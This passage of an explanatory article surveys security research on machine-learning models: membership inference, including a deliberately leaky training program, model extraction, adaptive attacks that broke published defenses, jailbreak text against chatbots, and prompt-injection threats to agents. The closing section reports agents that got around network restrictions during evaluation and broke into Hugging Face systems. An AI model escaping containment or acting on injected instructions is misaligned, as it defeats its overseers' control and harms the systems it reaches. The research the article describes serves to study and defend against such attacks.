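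Overfitting is therefore sufficient for a leak. The researchers also tested an attack that queries the model once and compares the resulting loss, a finer measure of error, with the model's average training loss. The attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* required hundreds of extra models. The table shows how often each attack was correct when it identified a record as training data.

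| Images | One-query attack | Attack with hundreds of models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 69.4% | 72–74% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 87.4% | Over 99% |

Yeom and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits the advantage of any such attack to e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 this bound is about 0.105, or roughly 55% correct guesses. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is no limit, since the advantage can never exceed 1. The theorem is only useful when ε is below about 0.69, so it cannot explain why ε = 1 worked fairly well against the warfarin attack.

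But avoiding overfitting does not guarantee privacy. The researchers proved this with a training program that secretly helps the attacker. For every real record, the program adds a disguised one, using a secret key to generate both the input and its label. An attacker with the key can work out the disguised version of any record, send it to the model and check for the expected label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so the gap between training and test error hardly changes, but the attacker can identify training records almost perfectly. The researchers built this into image networks with little loss of accuracy.

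This case is contrived because it requires a dishonest training program. It shows that doing well on new data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its training data private, but it doesn't show that honestly trained models that do well on new data leak much.

### Copying a model

Model extraction means copying a model's behavior by querying it. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Chandrasekaran's work with Jha was on much simpler models.

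Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that extracting a model could take very few queries when a service returns confidence scores. If a model has *d* inputs and their weighted sum can be computed from its score, each query gives one equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find all the weights. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues considered services that return only a label.

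They pointed out that machine learning already studies this problem as active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labeled so that it needs fewer of them. Suppose a model answers "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. An attacker who queries the midpoint, then keeps querying the midpoint of the half that must contain the threshold, finds it to within a thousandth in ten queries. Reaching that precision with random examples would take on the order of a thousand. Any active-learning method that can create its own inputs is therefore also an extraction attack, and needs the same number of queries.

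The researchers tested this on linear classifiers, which give one answer if a weighted sum of the inputs is positive and another if it is negative. They needed 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price, to make an almost exact copy of one with 64 inputs. On kernel support vector machines, a more complex kind of classifier, their attack was 5 to 224 times more efficient than that of Tramèr and colleagues.

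A service might defend itself by deliberately giving some wrong answers. If it flips every answer with the same probability, and that probability is below one half, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this works if the noise is fresh each time. By their formula, an attack that takes 900 queries without noise would take about 1.8 million, costing around $180, when 40% of answers are wrong and the attacker wants 90% confidence. A better algorithm needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65. The defense would also give legitimate customers wrong answers 40% of the time.

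Noise that depends on the input works better. In one such defense, from other researchers, the service learns a family of accurate classifiers and picks one at random for each query. This stopped the active-learning attacks, but ordinary learning from a batch of labeled examples still recovered the model. The researchers concluded that a service may have to give up some accuracy to prevent copying.

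The low prices apply to small models whose general form the attacker already knows. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) used the same link with active learning to question the wider research on extraction. It argued that if attackers could copy complex models with one or two thousand queries, active learning should work equally well, and in practice it does not. The paper attributed most of the reported success to data the attackers already had. That criticism applies less to the $0.09 result, because the attack generated all its own inputs, than to the earlier paper's method for decision trees, which starts from a pool of unlabeled data.

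## How the threat models and attacks were taken up

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It is voluntary guidance, so it is better evidence of what specialists consider standard than of what companies do. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), cites at least seven papers that Jha co-wrote, but not the one with the threat models.

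### NIST's categories

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Against models that make predictions, an attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Capabilities include control over the training data and permission to query the model. They divide the attacker's knowledge into the usual white-box, gray-box and black-box categories.

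All four goals in the 2015 grid by Papernot, Jha and their co-authors fall under a single NIST goal, which is to make the system give wrong answers. The levels of attacker knowledge overlap more. One of NIST's gray-box examples is an attacker who knows a model and its parameters but not its training data, the same knowledge the saliency-map attack assumed. But NIST credits earlier classifications to Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli and to Octavian Suciu and colleagues. NIST's 449 references do not include the 2015 attack paper, and its account of white-box attacks leaves out the saliency-map attack. The similar categories are therefore weak evidence that NIST took anything from the grid, especially since other researchers had been classifying attackers since 2006.

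The privacy papers received much more recognition. Vassilev and colleagues credit Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart with introducing model inversion for classifiers. They cite Chandrasekaran's paper with Jha for using active learning to extract models with fewer queries. They call the one-query membership attack by Yeom and colleagues one of the most efficient and widely used.

Researchers also use membership attacks to measure privacy. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. For example, the 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, far above the roughly 0.69 at which the bound by Yeom and colleagues stops being useful. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model by attacking it to see how much it leaks. Auditors can use membership inference, though planting easily recognized records in the training data may give better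 estimates.

### What a citation count misses

NIST cites the distillation paper as a defense that Carlini and Wagner's attack beat, and it praises the attack by Yeom and colleagues. Each reference counts as one citation, so a high citation count for the distillation paper would be weak evidence of how many people ever used or believed in the defense.

Counts also don't show who did the work. Jha is not the first author of any paper on NIST's list, while Carlini is the first author of 14. Papernot is an author of at least nine, only two of them with Jha. These figures don't measure how much Jha contributed to a paper, since senior computer scientists often list their students first.

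Papernot's group needed only the target's labels to train the substitute models for their attack. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, mistakenly say the group used the target's scores.

### The adaptive attack becomes the standard test

The failure of distillation as a defense influenced later practice. Carlini and Wagner's attack on distillation was an early example of an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. In 2017 the same two researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

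Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. One of their techniques works against defenses that process the image in a way that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs this step normally when computing the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The approximation only has to be good enough to show which way to change the image.

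Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defenses in 2020. They argued that researchers who propose a defense should design new attacks against it, because running well-known attacks is not enough. Vassilev and colleagues now give much the same advice, and their definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the defense. In 2025, researchers tested defenses for language models and found that adaptive attackers could still get past most of them.

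Most of the credit for this rule belongs to Carlini, Wagner and their co-authors. The distillation paper contributed mainly as a prominent example of what goes wrong without it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, three kinds of defense have held up:

- adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs and is expensive
- randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, with a mathematical guarantee for small enough changes
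- formal verification, which proves properties of a network but takes a lot of computation

The last comes from the field in which Jha started.

### Jha as the attacker

Jha later used adaptive attacks on other people's defenses. In 2022 he and Xi Wu, his co-author on the distillation defense, joined Jiefeng Chen and two others in attacking transductive defenses. These defenses update the model using the inputs it is about to classify, so an attacker who prepares adversarial examples for the current model faces a different one. Chen and colleagues simulated the update. They attacked the model, let the defense retrain it on the result, added the retrained model to a collection, and looked for inputs that fooled the whole collection. Repeating this broke defenses that had withstood standard attacks. They also found that one transductive method, adversarially retraining the model from a new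 random start at test time, made it considerably more robust to the attacks they tried.

In 2023, Ryan Feng, Jha and colleagues developed an attack on stateful defenses, which remember earlier queries and reject new ones that look too similar. These defenses had worked very well against the many black-box attacks that estimate gradients by sending long runs of nearly identical images. The new attack uses the rejections to find how different two queries must be for the defense to accept both, then spaces its queries accordingly. On several datasets, this raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100%.

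In 2021, Jha worked with Carlini, who had earlier broken distillation, and other colleagues to apply the same approach to privacy. They attacked InstaHide, a scheme meant to let people share training images safely by blending each one with others and randomly flipping the signs of the pixel values. They undid much of the disguise and recovered recognizable images. They also proved that no encoding of this kind can meet a stronger definition of privacy.

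### Fredrikson, Papernot and Chandrasekaran

Fredrikson moved from model inversion to attacks on language models. In 2023 Andy Zou, Fredrikson and two others showed that automatically generated text could make chatbots answer requests they had been trained to refuse, and that the same text often worked on several models, another case of transferability. Fredrikson also co-wrote a 2024 paper on a defense that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output, and co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues cite both papers. Jha co-wrote neither, so they are evidence of Jha's influence only through Fredrikson's training.

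Papernot's most practical contribution was probably CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks that he started with Goodfellow in 2016. It gave researchers standard implementations to test their defenses with, so that a defense would not look strong just because someone had programmed an attack badly. It did not replace adaptive attacks, since a library cannot contain an attack designed for a defense that nobody has proposed yet. Papernot later worked at Google before joining the University of Toronto.

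In 2021, Papernot and Chandrasekaran published an influential method of machine unlearning with Lucas Bourtoule and others, but not Jha. It aims to remove a person's data from a trained model without retraining the whole model. The method divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. It also saves copies of each model during training. If the data is split into ten equal parts and one person asks for deletion, only the model trained on that person's part has to be retrained, starting from the last copy saved before their data was used. That takes at most a tenth of the original work. However, each model is trained on less data, which can lower accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues class the method as exact unlearning, which gives stronger privacy guarantees than adjusting the existing model but takes more computation.

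### Do real attackers change pixels?

Much of this research assumes that the attacker starts with a particular image and may change it only slightly. Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2018 that few papers identify a real attacker who faces that restriction. Spammers, for example, can write whatever gets through the filter, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

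Later evidence mostly supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The detector judges web pages by their appearance, and the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among the samples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimization. A more sophisticated attack might have made the system confidently wrong, in which case the page would not have been in the sample. But fraudsters elsewhere have also used simple methods. The face recognition company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including people wearing masks or showing videos of someone else.

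The attack closest to Jha and Papernot's work targeted Proofpoint's email protection system. Researchers trained a copy of the model and used what they learned from it to get past the real one, which is essentially the substitute-model attack applied to a commercial product. NIST lists it as a demonstration by researchers rather than a criminal attack.

The criticism applies to the saliency-map and substitute attacks even though they often changed the image visibly, because both were based on the assumption that the original digit had to stay readable. It does not apply to model inversion, membership inference or model extraction, in which the attacker has no image to preserve.

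In 2018, Tommaso Dreossi, Jha and Sanjit Seshia argued that researchers should judge an adversarial example by its real-world meaning and its effect on the whole system, not by the number or size of the pixel changes. One of their examples was an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If the network misses a distant car in one frame but the brakes still work in time, the mistake does no harm. It is more useful to search for realistic scenes, with different positions, colors or lighting, in which the network's mistake leads to a crash.

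This approach draws heavily on model checking, which also tests whether a system can reach a bad state. It addresses the complaint that small pixel changes are an arbitrary measure, but not the complaint about real attackers, because a scene that causes a crash may be one that nobody would set up. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia described their results as preliminary.

### From models to agents

Jha's recent work applies the same idea to AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and email. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), Jha and his former student Mihai Christodorescu argued that researchers should study the security of the whole system instead of the model alone. Kamalika Chaudhuri, who had worked with Jha on model extraction, was a co-author.

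One of the main threats is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out that if a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases in which it fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the 2018 tutorial, Jha had made much the same argument about classifiers with 99% accuracy.

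They therefore want ordinary software outside the model to enforce the rules. The oldest of their principles is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Suppose a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but do nothing else in the user's account. Then a hidden instruction to delete the project would fail even if it fooled the model.

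The difficulty is writing the rules. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's task can change with every message. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is safe but throws away useful context. If it keeps the memory, text from an attacker may influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues left this as an open problem.

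*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, takes a firmer position than the 2025 paper, which had treated the model as an unreliable part of the machinery that keeps a system secure. The follow-up treats the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats any program it runs. One reason it gives is the history of defenses for image classifiers, for which it cites the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. It also holds that a forbidden action is not a security violation if the system blocks it, which is close to how Dreossi, Jha and Seshia wanted to judge adversarial examples.

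Besides least privilege, the follow-up recommends tracking where information comes from and where it may go. This is hard with a language model because the model mixes everything it reads. If an agent has read a confidential file and a web page, the system has to assume that anything the agent writes afterward could contain both secrets and an attacker's instructions. Strict rules would then stop the agent from sending anything, even a harmless reply.

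A more serious objection is that a capable enough model will find a way out of any system that contains it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off, got around network restrictions through a shared software service and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to bad design, since the service could make internet requests that the agents could not. That explanation is plausible, but such a gap is easier to find after an escape than before one. The paper accepts that such systems are difficult to build and that the incident shows the need for better containment.

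In October, incidents like this prompted *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories. The letter calls for more research on alignment and containment, and in the meantime asks organizations to disconnect models with strong hacking abilities from the internet by default and to report containment failures to a new international body. Chandrasekaran, Fernandes and Apruzzese signed it, as did Boneh and Evans, who had belonged to the National Science Foundation center with Jha. Fredrikson's name is not on the list.
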